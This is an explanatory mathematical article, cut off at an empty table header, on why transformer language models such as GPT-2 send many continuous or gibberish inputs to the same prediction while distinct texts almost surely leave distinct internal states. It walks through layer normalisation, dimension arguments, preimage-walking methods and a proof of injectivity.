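# Why transformers give the same output for many different inputs, including gibberish

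## Tokens, embeddings and the maps between input and output

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. Software first converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the transformer does arithmetic on those vectors to compute a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. Many different inputs lead to the same prediction. Some are ordinary paraphrases. Others are nonsense prompts, which are sequences of real word pieces that read as gibberish but produce a chosen output. Still others are vectors that correspond to no text. Researchers find these last two kinds by numerical optimisation.

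*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never produce exactly the same internal state in a transformer. This second finding is compatible with the first because the two concern different mathematical functions, both called "the model". The vocabulary and arithmetic needed to tell those functions apart are easiest to learn on a small model.

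### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a decoder-only transformer, which means it processes text from left to right and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its smallest version is far weaker than current models, but it has the same basic design and anyone can download its weights. Hugging Face, a company that distributes those weights, lists this version's dimensions on its documentation page *GPT-2*: vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a context of at most 1,024 tokens, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

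A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens, the items of the model's fixed vocabulary, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2's tokenizer counts a preceding space as part of the token, so it splits "The sky is" into "The", " sky" and " is". In Hugging Face's example, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space, and the model keeps a separate vector for each.

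That vector is the token's embedding. The model looks it up in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position:

$$x_i = E_{s_i} + P_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, $E$ is the embedding table and $P$ is the table of position vectors. The embedding table holds 50,257 × 768 numbers, about 38.6 million. "The sky is" is now an array of three vectors, 2,304 numbers in all, and the rest of the network receives only this array.

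The later arithmetic doesn't require the three vectors to come from the table. The 50,257 embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. The average of the embeddings for " sky" and " sea" is almost certainly not any token's embedding, but the network processes it like any other vector. A continuous input is a sequence of vectors fed in where token embeddings normally go, whether or not the vectors match any tokens.

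The array then passes through the 12 layers, or blocks. Each block has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For position $i$ an attention head computes a weight for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$b_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V a_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K a_j)\cdot(Q a_i)/\sqrt{64}\big)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\big((K a_k)\cdot(Q a_i)/\sqrt{64}\big)}$$

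The $a_j$ are the incoming vectors, $K$, $Q$ and $V$ are matrices learned in training, and 64 is the size of each head (768 divided by 12). The weights are positive and add up to 1. Position 1, "The", can draw only on itself. Position 3, " is", can draw on all three positions, which is how information about " sky" reaches the vector used to predict the next word. The second part of the block, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a smooth nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix.

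Both parts sit inside the same wrapper. Its first ingredient is layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are those of the 768 entries of $x$. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from training, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.00001 in GPT-2, that prevents division by zero. If $f$ stands for either attention or the MLP, the full step is

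$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Engineers call this a pre-normalised block because the normalisation comes before $f$. The term $x$ that the block adds back at the end is the residual connection.

Layer normalisation discards a vector's mean and almost all of its scale, as vectors of two numbers show (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$). The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and variance 1, and its output is very nearly (−1, 1). The vector (101, 103) has mean 102 and variance 1, and its output is exactly the same. The output for (2, 6) differs from the other two by about four millionths per entry, and only because of $\varepsilon$. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, leave out $\varepsilon$ to keep the presentation simple, so their formula removes scale completely. Nikolaou and colleagues keep $\varepsilon$ because their proof needs a function that is smooth everywhere.

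The block as a whole keeps the information that normalisation removes, because the residual connection adds the original vectors back. Suppose that $f$ returns (5, 0) for the normalised vector that (1, 3) and (101, 103) share. The block then outputs (6, 3) and (106, 103), which are exactly as far apart as the inputs were. Two different inputs can produce the same output only if $f$ adds different amounts to them and the difference exactly cancels the gap between them.

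After the twelfth block there are again three vectors of 768 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last of them, the one at " is". This is the last-token state, $r$. A final layer normalisation and one more matrix, $U$, turn it into 50,257 scores, one per token, known as logits:

$$z = U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)$$

GPT-2 uses its embedding table again as $U$, so the logit for " blue" is simply the dot product of the normalised state with the embedding of " blue". The softmax function then converts logits to probabilities:

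$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The output distribution is the list of probabilities for all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

A separate procedure then chooses a token from the network's output distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again, repeating until the text ends. If it picks " blue" after "The sky is", the next input has four tokens. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the prefix "So long and thanks for". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token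 at random according to the probabilities, so it would take "the" about a third of the time.

### Injective, surjective, collision, preimage set

A map, or function, is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Doubling is injective on the real numbers, so only 3 gives 6, but squaring is not, since 3 and −3 both give 9.

A map is surjective if every point in its output space is the output for some input. Doubling a real number can give any real number (−8, for instance, comes from −4), so it is surjective, but squaring is not, because no real number has −1 as its square.

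A collision is a pair of different inputs with exactly the same output. For example, (2, 5) and (3, 4) collide under addition because both sum to 7. The pairs (2, 5) and (3, 4.001) do not collide, because their sums, 7 and 7.001, are close but not equal.

The preimage set of an output is the set of all inputs that the map sends to it. Under squaring, the preimage set of 9 is $\{3, -3\}$. Under addition of two real numbers, the preimage set of 7 is the line of all pairs $(t, 7-t)$.

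Whether a map is injective depends on which inputs it accepts as well as on its formula. Consider $(x, y) \mapsto x + \sqrt{2}\,y$. If $x$ and $y$ can be any real numbers, every output comes from a whole line of inputs. For example, $(0, 1)$ and $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ both give $\sqrt{2}$. If $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers, no two inputs give the same output, because a collision would make $\sqrt{2}$ a ratio of two whole numbers. The permitted inputs then form a grid of isolated points, and each line contains at most one of them.

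Token embeddings are also isolated points, so the comparison applies reasonably well to transformers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction for language models. They are not invertible in the strict sense, because normalisation, attention and the MLP's linear maps are all non-injective, but they are invertible in an "input-restricted sense", where actual text is the only permitted input.

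### Which map?

"The model" can refer to at least four maps, which differ in their inputs, outputs, or both. The sizes below are for a three-token prompt in GPT-2 small.

| Map | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) continuous input to last-token state | any 2,304 numbers | 768 numbers |
| (b) continuous input to the states at all positions | any 2,304 numbers | 2,304 numbers |
| (c) token sequence to last-token state | one of about 127 trillion token sequences | 768 numbers |
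| (d) token sequence to generated text | one of about 127 trillion token sequences | a string of tokens |

Map (a) is not injective once the input has more than one position, because no continuous function can map 2,304 free numbers to 768 without collisions. Map (b) outputs as many numbers as it takes in, so this argument does not apply to it, and whether it has collisions depends on the particular weights. Jiang and Haghtalab study whether map (b) is surjective, meaning that every sequence of output vectors comes from some sequence of input vectors.

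Nikolaou and colleagues prove that map (c) is injective "almost surely", meaning with probability one over the random initial weights. The map cannot be surjective, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens allow only finitely many texts, and finitely many points cannot fill a continuous space.

Map (d) is the one that users see, and it has collisions in abundance. Two unrelated questions that both ask for a yes or a no will often get the same answer. Counting alone shows how common agreement must be for a single step. There are about 127 trillion three-token prompts and only 50,257 tokens that could follow, so under greedy decoding at least one token must come next after 2.5 billion or more of those prompts. (Under sampling, (d) is not strictly a function at all, because the same prompt can give different text on two runs.)

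Confusion between the last two maps led to a small public dispute. When the theorem appeared, thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots on X to refute it, according to a blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*. A screenshot of two prompts with the same answer shows a collision in map (d), so it can't refute a theorem about map (c). Anyone who says "transformers are injective" needs to specify the map, because the statement is almost surely true of (c) and false of (a) and (d).

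The maps also differ in who can use them. Anyone who runs GPT-2 on their own machine can use the `inputs_embeds` option in Hugging Face's software to pass the model vectors instead of token numbers. Text typed into a chat window has to go through the tokenizer and the embedding table, which returns only its own 50,257 rows. Maps (a) and (b) are therefore open only to people with access to the vectors, usually the developer, the operator of the service, or anyone if the developer has published the weights. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their results assume this kind of direct control and that typical deployments of language models do not offer it.

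### What counts as the same output

"Same output" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, two inputs give the same output when their last-token states are equal in all 768 numbers. The model computes the output probabilities from that state by fixed arithmetic, so equal states always give equal output distributions.

The same output distribution does not imply the same state. In GPT-2, adding 0.5 to every entry of a last-token state changes the state but leaves all 50,257 probabilities unchanged, because the final layer normalisation subtracts the mean. This matters for the theorem about map (c), because Nikolaou and colleagues define the state as the one before that normalisation. They prove that the states differ, but showing that the distributions differ would take a separate argument.

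Agreement on the single most likely token is an even weaker condition. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the most likely token is "all", with a probability of 0.44. A prompt after which "all" had a probability of 0.99 would have the same top token but a very different distribution. Unless two tokens are tied for first place, a small enough change to the last-token state in any direction leaves the top token the same, so the states that share a top token fill a solid region of the state space.

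The loosest standard is roughly similar text. Most readers would accept "The sky is blue today" and "Today the sky looks blue" as similar, though a stricter person or program might not. This standard requires no exact match, but it covers a whole passage, while the other three cover a single prediction. Two inputs that agree on one prediction can differ on the next. Suppose two continuous inputs give exactly the same last-token state, and greedy decoding appends " blue" to both. When the model processes " blue", attention in every layer draws on the vectors at all the earlier positions. Those vectors can still differ between the two inputs, so the next prediction may differ.

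## Why many continuous inputs give the same output

GPT-2 small receives a ten-token prompt as 7,680 numbers but predicts the next token from only 768. That difference in size alone forces some different continuous inputs to give the same output. The rest of the network can carry forward information that one part discards, so the more familiar explanation, that individual parts discard information, is weaker than it looks.

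### What the parts discard

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes layer normalisation as removing the component of $x$ along **1**, the vector whose entries are all 1, and rescaling what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$ (about 27.7 in GPT-2 small, ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$). These steps discard the mean of $x$ and the length of what remains, which both differ from one input vector to the next. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can't restore this information because they are the same for every input vector.

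Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. *LEMON* (2023) gives its formula, with a learned vector that plays the part of $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

*Dead Directions* (2026) proves that the outputs of layer normalisation never vary along one direction, computable from $\gamma$ alone, and that RMSNorm has no such direction. In exact arithmetic, RMSNorm gives different outputs for different inputs if no entry of $\gamma$ is zero, because a longer vector in the same direction always gives a slightly longer output. The difference is only a few millionths for vectors of ordinary size, so in practice the output keeps almost no information about the input's length.

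Attention replaces a set of vectors with a weighted average, and many sets have the same average. Suppose that vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ enter a block at positions 1, 2 and 3. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ leaves the block's output at position 3 exactly as it was, because the weight on each vector depends only on that vector and on $w$. A model with a single block would therefore have the same last-token state for both orders. A second block usually breaks the tie. In the first block, position 1 draws only on itself while position 2 draws on both, so exchanging the inputs does not simply exchange the results. (The vectors here already include the position vectors, so exchanging two words in a text is a different operation.)

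The MLP's activation function can also map different numbers to the same output. ReLU, the older choice, turns every negative number into 0. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near $x = -0.75$ and rises back towards 0 as $x$ decreases further, so −0.5 and −1.049 both give about −0.154.

Softmax, finally, ignores a constant added to all its inputs, inside each attention head as well as at the end of the network.

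### Why a lossy part can sit inside a lossless whole

These losses prove little by themselves, mainly because of the residual connection, which adds the input $x$ back to the output $f(x)$. For example, $f(x) = |x|/2$ sends both 2 and −2 to 1, but $x + f(x)$ sends 2 to 3 and −2 to −1, and it never sends two different numbers to the same value.

*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) gives a general condition that guarantees $x + f(x)$ has different outputs for different inputs. The condition is that $f$ never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, for some $L$ below 1. If two inputs are a distance $D$ apart, adding $f$ can reduce that distance by at most $LD$, so the outputs stay at least $(1-L)D$ apart. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) restates the condition and gives a way to recover the input from an output $y$ by starting with any guess $x$ and repeatedly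 replacing it with $y - f(x)$. For $y = 3$ in the example above, starting from 3 gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625 and so on, approaching 2.

Nothing in GPT-2's training keeps its blocks within this limit, and layer normalisation makes the limit hard to meet. Near a vector whose entries are almost equal, normalisation multiplies small differences by up to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about 316 in GPT-2. Meeting the limit is sufficient to prevent collisions but not necessary, so exceeding it does not prove that a collision exists.

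A lossy part may also be harmless because the vectors that reach it never differ only in the way it ignores. GPT-2's MLP widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 before the activation function and narrows it to 768 afterwards. The narrowing matrix must send at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. But all 3,072 numbers are computed from 768, so the widened vectors lie on a surface of at most 768 dimensions, and the matrix may well be one-to-one on that surface. Similarly, the final softmax can merge two normalised states only if their logits differ by the same amount in all 50,257 places. The logits are computed from the state's 768 numbers by the fixed matrix $U$, so this can't happen for two different normalised states unless some combination of $U$'s columns has the same value in every row.

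### A collision that needs no search

In GPT-2, one of these losses does reach the end of the network, and it gives exact collisions that are easy to write down. If we add 5 to each of the 768 numbers in the first of the three vectors for "The sky is", the first layer normalisation removes the added 5 when it subtracts the mean, so attention computes exactly what it would have computed before. The residual connection then adds attention's output to the shifted vector, so each entry is still 5 higher than it would have been. The layer normalisation before the MLP removes this 5 in the same way, as do those in all the later blocks. The extra 5 stays in position 1 through the whole network, but every part that reads from position 1 subtracts it first. The last-token state, at position 3, is therefore the same in all 768 numbers.

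Any constant works, and so does any position except the last. At the last position a constant changes the state, though not the output distribution. Later predictions read the earlier positions through layer normalisation, so the agreement continues through any amount of generated text. (A real computer rounds its arithmetic, which may introduce tiny differences.)

This loss has little effect on ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, and found that the internal vectors already have almost no component along **1** on average. A continuous input, however, can have a large component along **1**. This method doesn't work in a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so the argument for collisions there has to rest on dimension.

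### The argument from dimension

If a continuous map between spaces of equal dimension is one-to-one on an open region, the image of that region is also open, meaning it contains a small ball around each of its points. This is Brouwer's theorem on invariance of domain. *Domain invariance* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the full statement.

Let $F$ be the map from ten input vectors to the last-token state, and suppose that it had no collisions. Appending 6,912 zeros to every output would then give a continuous one-to-one map from 7,680 numbers to 7,680 numbers, so its image would contain small balls. But every point of the image has zeros in its last 6,912 entries, and every ball contains points that don't, so $F$ must have collisions. The same reasoning works for $n$ vectors of any dimension $d$ whenever $n$ is at least 2. It uses only continuity, so the result holds for any weights,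 trained or not, and inside any open region, however small.

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem says more about where collisions lie. If a continuous map assigns $k$ numbers to each point on the surface of a ball in $k+1$ dimensions, some pair of opposite points receives the same $k$ numbers. The textbook illustration is that at any moment two opposite points on Earth have the same temperature and the same air pressure. Let $E$ stand for the embeddings of a ten-token prompt. For every radius, there is a displacement $v$ of that length such that

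$$F(E+v) = F(E-v)$$

A sphere in 769 dimensions is enough for an output of 768 numbers. The first two vectors hold 1,536 numbers between them, so we can get two inputs with the same output by changing only those vectors and leaving the last eight exactly as they are in the prompt. The theorem guarantees that these two inputs give the same output as each other, but not that either gives the same output as the prompt.

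### The surface through a prompt

Whether other inputs near the prompt give the same output depends on the Jacobian at the prompt, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For example, let $F(x,y) = x^2 + y^2$. At (3, 4), the output is 25 and the Jacobian is (6, 8). A step of length 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the output to 25.1001. A step of the same length in the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) raises it only to 25.0001. The Jacobian sends this second direction to zero, so the output is unchanged to first order. The preimage set of 25 is a circle of radius 5, and the output still rises slightly because the step is straight and the circle curves away from it.

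For ten GPT-2 tokens, the Jacobian has 768 rows and 7,680 columns, so the last-token state doesn't change to first order along at least 7,680 − 768 = 6,912 independent input directions. If the Jacobian has full rank, the implicit function theorem implies that the inputs near the prompt with exactly the same last-token state form a smooth surface of 6,912 dimensions, or $(n-1)d$ in general. Adding the same constant to every entry of the state also leaves the output distribution unchanged, which gives at least one more input direction that preserves the output.

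One would expect the Jacobian to have full rank, and there is some mathematical support for this. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last-token state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. So if the Jacobian has full rank at a single continuous input, it has full rank at all of them except a set of zero volume. A given prompt could still fall in that set, because the prompts are finitely many points and have zero volume themselves. If the rank did drop at a prompt, even more directions would leave the state unchanged to first order, but the exact matches might no longer form a smooth surface.

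The figure of 6,912 also leaves out directions that change the state only slightly. The singular values of a Jacobian measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and in large models a few appear to be much larger than the rest. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports exact Jacobians for four models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, on 96 prompts, and fits power laws to the decline of their singular values. These Jacobians run from the middle block to the last, so they omit the first half of the network. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the whole path from the input embeddings, in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and finds extremely low rank on a prompt about a bridge out of Marin. Its matrices are "detached" Jacobians, which treat quantities such as the normalisation factors as constants, so they are only indirect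 evidence about true sensitivity.

The same counting argument applies to several predictions at once. If the next eight tokens of the text are fixed and the last-token state must match at each of nine successive predictions, there are 9 × 768 = 6,912 output numbers. This is still fewer than the 7,680 input numbers, so collisions must exist. With a tenth prediction the two counts are equal and the argument no longer applies, although in GPT-2 the constant shifts still leave the outputs unchanged.

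If only the most likely token has to match, the surfaces become solid regions. Barring a tie for first place, a small enough change to the last-token state leaves the top token the same, and because the network is continuous, a small enough change to the input changes that state only slightly. Each prompt is therefore inside a 7,680-dimensional ball of continuous inputs that share its top token. Such a ball also exists for a whole greedy completion of fixed length, since the completion consists of finitely many such choices. This argument doesn't determine how large the ball is. In *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, Badger added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every number in a prompt's embeddings and found that GPT-2's decoded output typically stayed the same.

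### Equal dimensions are not enough

With a single input vector, or when the output is the states at all positions, the dimension argument does not apply. Collisions can still occur, depending on the weights. This residual block, which acts on one number, has them:

$$g(x) = x - \frac{2x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 0.01}}$$

The fraction $x/\sqrt{x^2+0.01}$ is RMSNorm in one dimension with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no learned scale, and $f$ multiplies it by −2. The output is 0 when $x = 0$. It is also 0 when the square root equals 2, which happens at $x = 1.9975$ and $x = -1.9975$. In fact every output strictly between about −1.607 and 1.607 comes from three different inputs. No output is missing either. The subtracted term never exceeds 2 in size, so $g$ runs continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity and reaches every real number on the way. (Jiang and Haghtalab prove the corresponding result for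 blocks of any width.)

The slope of $g$ is −19 at 0 and 0.9975 at the other two points. These slopes are nonzero, so $g$ is one-to-one near each point. When the input and output dimensions are equal, a full-rank Jacobian prevents nearby inputs from giving the same output, but distant inputs can still do so because $g$ switches between increasing and decreasing. The slope at 0 is steep and negative because the normalisation magnifies small inputs, and it violates the condition from *Invertible Residual Networks* by a wide margin.

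### Walking along a preimage set

Knowing that a 6,912-dimensional surface passes through a prompt does not supply any other point on it. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, move along such sets step by step. They start from the ordinary notion of distance between outputs and carry it back to the inputs through the Jacobian $J$, which gives the pullback metric:

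$$G = J^{\top} J, \qquad v^{\top} G\, v = \lVert J v \rVert^2$$

Under this metric, the length of a small input step $v$ is the size of the change it causes in the output. A step along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue zero has length zero. For $x^2 + y^2$ at (3, 4), the eigenvalues are 100 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (0.8, −0.6), which points along the circle.

The SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) algorithm computes $G$ at the current input, finds the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, picks one at random, takes a short step along it and repeats. The default step length is the square root of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue divided by the largest, so the steps are shorter when the network stretches some directions far more than others. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, sets its step length the same way but follows eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues to change the output.

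The theory comes from earlier papers, beginning with *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022). It puts two inputs in the same group if a path of zero length joins them, and all the inputs in a group have the same output. Its companion, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), traces these groups in small networks, where they are curves rather than straight lines. A preimage set can consist of several groups with no zero-length path between them. In an extreme case, each of the three inputs that $g$ sends to 0 is a group of its own, so a walk along zero-length paths could not get from one to another.

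The theory assumes that each layer is onto and has a full-rank derivative. Benfenati and colleagues argue that transformers fit because their parts are smooth, but smoothness doesn't guarantee either property. Layer normalisation always sends the direction **1** to zero, and GELU decreases before it increases. The theory's local claims probably still hold, since an analytic network has constant rank at almost every input, but its global claims are less certain for a real transformer than for the idealised one.

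Benfenati and colleagues ran both algorithms for 1,000 steps on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one. They counted how often two classes swapped places in the model's ranking. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with steps ten times the default length, SiMEC caused 0.12 swaps on average and SiMExp caused 18.70. On a text classifier, the averages were 0 and 3.64. SiMEC also kept the original class's probability steadier than a baseline with the same average step size that followed the output's gradient and added noise.

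These results support the method, but applying it to the classifiers was easier than applying it to GPT-2 would be. Ten class probabilities impose far fewer conditions than 768 state numbers, and for text the researchers changed only the token that mattered most to the prediction. The method also requires a lot of computation. The time for the eigenvalue calculation grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and the text experiments took about 0.3 seconds per token per step on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. For ten GPT-2 tokens, $G$ would have 59 million entries. The researchers suggest computing only part of the decomposition for larger models.

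Badger also tried, on GPT-2 itself, two walks that need less computation, starting from "The sky is blue." The orthogonal walk computes the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. This gradient has five rows of 768 numbers, one row per token. The walk finds a vector perpendicular to all five rows, adds a hundredth of it to every embedding, and repeats. It failed badly. The vector was not accurately perpendicular with 32-bit arithmetic. Using 64-bit arithmetic fixed this, but the output typically moved more than 20 times as far as the input, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

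Badger blames poor conditioning, meaning that the network stretches some directions much more than others, so a slight error or a finite step has a large effect. That may be part of the reason, but the method also has a simpler flaw, which is that a step perpendicular to the gradient of a sum preserves only the sum. If one output rises by 3 and another falls by 3, the sum stays the same even though both outputs have changed. The walk imposes five conditions on each step, but the output for five tokens has at least 3,840 numbers that must stay constant.

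The clamped walk worked much better. Each step randomly splits the 768 coordinates into two groups, adds noise to one group, and then uses gradient descent on the other to bring the whole output back towards its original value. Because each step corrects the error in the actual output, curvature does not push the walk steadily off course. With all 12 blocks of GPT-2 and without the final matrix $U$, the input moved 10 times as far as the output. With fifty correction steps after each addition of noise instead of one, the ratio rose to nearly 100 or more. When Badger replaced the resulting vectors with nearby tokens, the sentence first became "elsius sky is blue." and eventually "elsius skyelsiuselsius."

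These collisions are only approximate. The walk was meant to preserve the states at all five positions, so the map had 3,840 input numbers and 3,840 output numbers, and exact matches close to the prompt may be rare in that case. GPT-2's constant shifts do not help here, because they change the state at the position where they are added. If the target had been only the last token's state, the Jacobian would have had at least 3,072 independent input directions that leave that state unchanged to first order.

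## Why different texts still leave different internal states

The continuous inputs that produce the same last-token state as a given ten-token prompt form a surface of 6,912 dimensions. Almost none of the points on it are texts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, and each is an isolated point in the space of arrays of 7,680 numbers. Two of these prompts share a last-token state only if one such surface passes exactly through both. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this has probability zero, and that texts of different lengths also have probability zero of sharing a last-token state.

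Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, meaning all the numbers that training adjusts, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token state after text $s$. The theorem assumes that the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, so that any set of zero volume has probability zero. Training then takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the result satisfies

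$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for every pair of texts that fit in the context.

### The proof with a single weight

The argument is easiest to follow in a model with one parameter, $w$, whose "texts" are pairs of whole numbers and whose state for $(x, y)$ is $x + wy$. The texts (3, 1) and (1, 2) have states $3 + w$ and $1 + 2w$. The squared distance between these states is $(2-w)^2$, which is zero only at $w = 2$. If $w is drawn at random from a normal distribution, the probability that it is exactly 2 is zero. Any two different texts have the same state for at most one value of $w$, so a finite number of texts gives finitely many such values, and the probability of drawing any of them is still zero.

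Training could move $w$ to 2, the value at which the two texts leave the same state. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, whose gradient is $w-2$. A gradient step of size 1 replaces $w$ by $w-(w-2)=2$, so every starting value lands on 2. A step of size 0.5 replaces $w$ by $(w+2)/2$, which halves the distance to 2, so only a model that started at 2 can land there. Unless it did, the two texts keep different states after any finite number of steps, but after 20 steps the gap between those states is less than a millionth of its original size. The theorem allows gaps this small because it guarantees that the states differ but sets no minimum difference.

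### The proof for a transformer

For a real transformer the squared distance depends on millions of parameters:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The proof first shows that $h$ is real-analytic in $\theta$. The network consists of sums, products, exponentials, smooth activation functions and divisions by quantities that are never zero, and combinations of these are analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. This step needs smooth functions because a function like ReLU is zero for every negative number without being zero everywhere.

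We still have to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, and for this we need only one parameter setting that gives the two texts different internal states. If the texts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can set all the attention and MLP matrices to zero. The residual connections then carry the last token's embedding and position vector to the end unchanged, and we can choose these vectors so that the two texts' final states differ.

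"The sky is" and "The sea is" need more work because they have the same length and the same last token. Nikolaou and colleagues give " sky" and " is" the same embedding $e$, give " sea" and "The" an embedding of zero, and mark position 2 with a vector perpendicular to $e$. One attention head at position 3 looks for that mark, places at least 99% of its weight on position 2, and reads how much of $e$ is there. In suitable units it reads at least 0.99 for " sky" and at most 0.01 for " sea". Every later block adds nothing, so the difference reaches the last-token state. (As printed, the construction fails when the second text's differing token is also the shared last token, as in "sky is" and "is is". Exchanging the roles of the two texts repairs it.)

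So each pair of texts produces the same internal state only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Only finitely many texts fit in the context, so the union of these sets over all pairs also has measure zero, and random initial parameters almost surely fall outside it.

The last part of the proof concerns training. A gradient-descent step with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and step size $\eta$ sends $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. If the determinant of this map's Jacobian is nonzero, the step stretches or bends a small region but cannot flatten it into a set of zero volume. The determinant is itself analytic, so again one good setting is enough. With every parameter at zero, it equals

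$$\left(1 - \eta^2 \lVert u \rVert^2\right)^d$$

where $u$ is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens and the training target. The length of $u$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size in the permitted range. Outside a set of measure zero, then, each step keeps regions of positive volume from collapsing, and the parameters almost surely stay out of the exceptional set. The same argument covers training on small batches of data in any order.

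One lemma behind this formula is false in general. It implies that the mixed second derivative of $xy$ is 0 at $x = 0$, but that derivative is 1. The formula still holds because, at the all-zero setting, the output of the final normalisation depends to first order only on the additive vector $\beta$.

### Where the assumptions matter

The theorem's definition of a transformer requires the model to add a learned vector for each position. GPT-2 does this, but Llama and many other newer models don't. They use rotary position encoding, which changes the attention weights according to the distance between tokens but adds nothing to the vectors that attention averages.

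Suppose such a model receives "sky" and then "sky sky", with nothing before them. In the second text, both positions start with the same vector, and any weighted average of two equal vectors is that vector. Every layer therefore leaves the two positions equal to each other and to the single position in the first text. Whatever the weights are, the last-token state is the same for both texts and for "sky" repeated any number of times. A special start-of-text token, which Llama's tokenizer normally adds, lets the states differ because the share of attention it receives can change with the number of repetitions.

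von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a version of the theorem with room for this case. At each layer, either the model fails to be injective at every parameter setting, or it is injective at all settings outside a closed set of measure zero. Repeated tokens under rotary encoding without a start token belong to the first possibility.

The smoothness assumption is mostly safe. Nikolaou and colleagues list 18 models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, that all use analytic activation functions. But several of them, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs. A small change in the weights can switch a token from one MLP to another, so the network as a whole isn't analytic and the proof doesn't directly cover it.

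The description of training is also idealised. Developers usually start normalisation scales at exactly 1 and biases at exactly 0, so the initial parameters don't have a density over all coordinates. The separating settings above can use these values, so the result at initialisation is easy to adapt, but the argument about training would need more work. Most developers also use the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. Von Strauss extends the result to any optimiser whose updates don't compress regions of positive volume into sets of zero volume. Von Strauss argues that Adam normally meets this condition, but excludes clipping and low-precision updates.

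Finally, computers store parameters as floating-point numbers, so only finitely many parameter settings can be stored. Together these settings have measure zero, so a result that holds outside a set of measure zero does not strictly rule out a collision at any of them. Evidence that real models avoid collisions therefore has to come from measurements on those models.

### Distances between real texts

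Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections called C4 and The Pile, and Python code on GitHub. For each model they compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, at different layers. Because computers round, they counted two states as equal if every coordinate agreed within a relative tolerance of $10^{-5}$ and an absolute tolerance of $10^{-8}$. No pair met this standard. The paper's layer-by-layer tables give these minimum distances, with the weights of the last two models stored in 4 bits:

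| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
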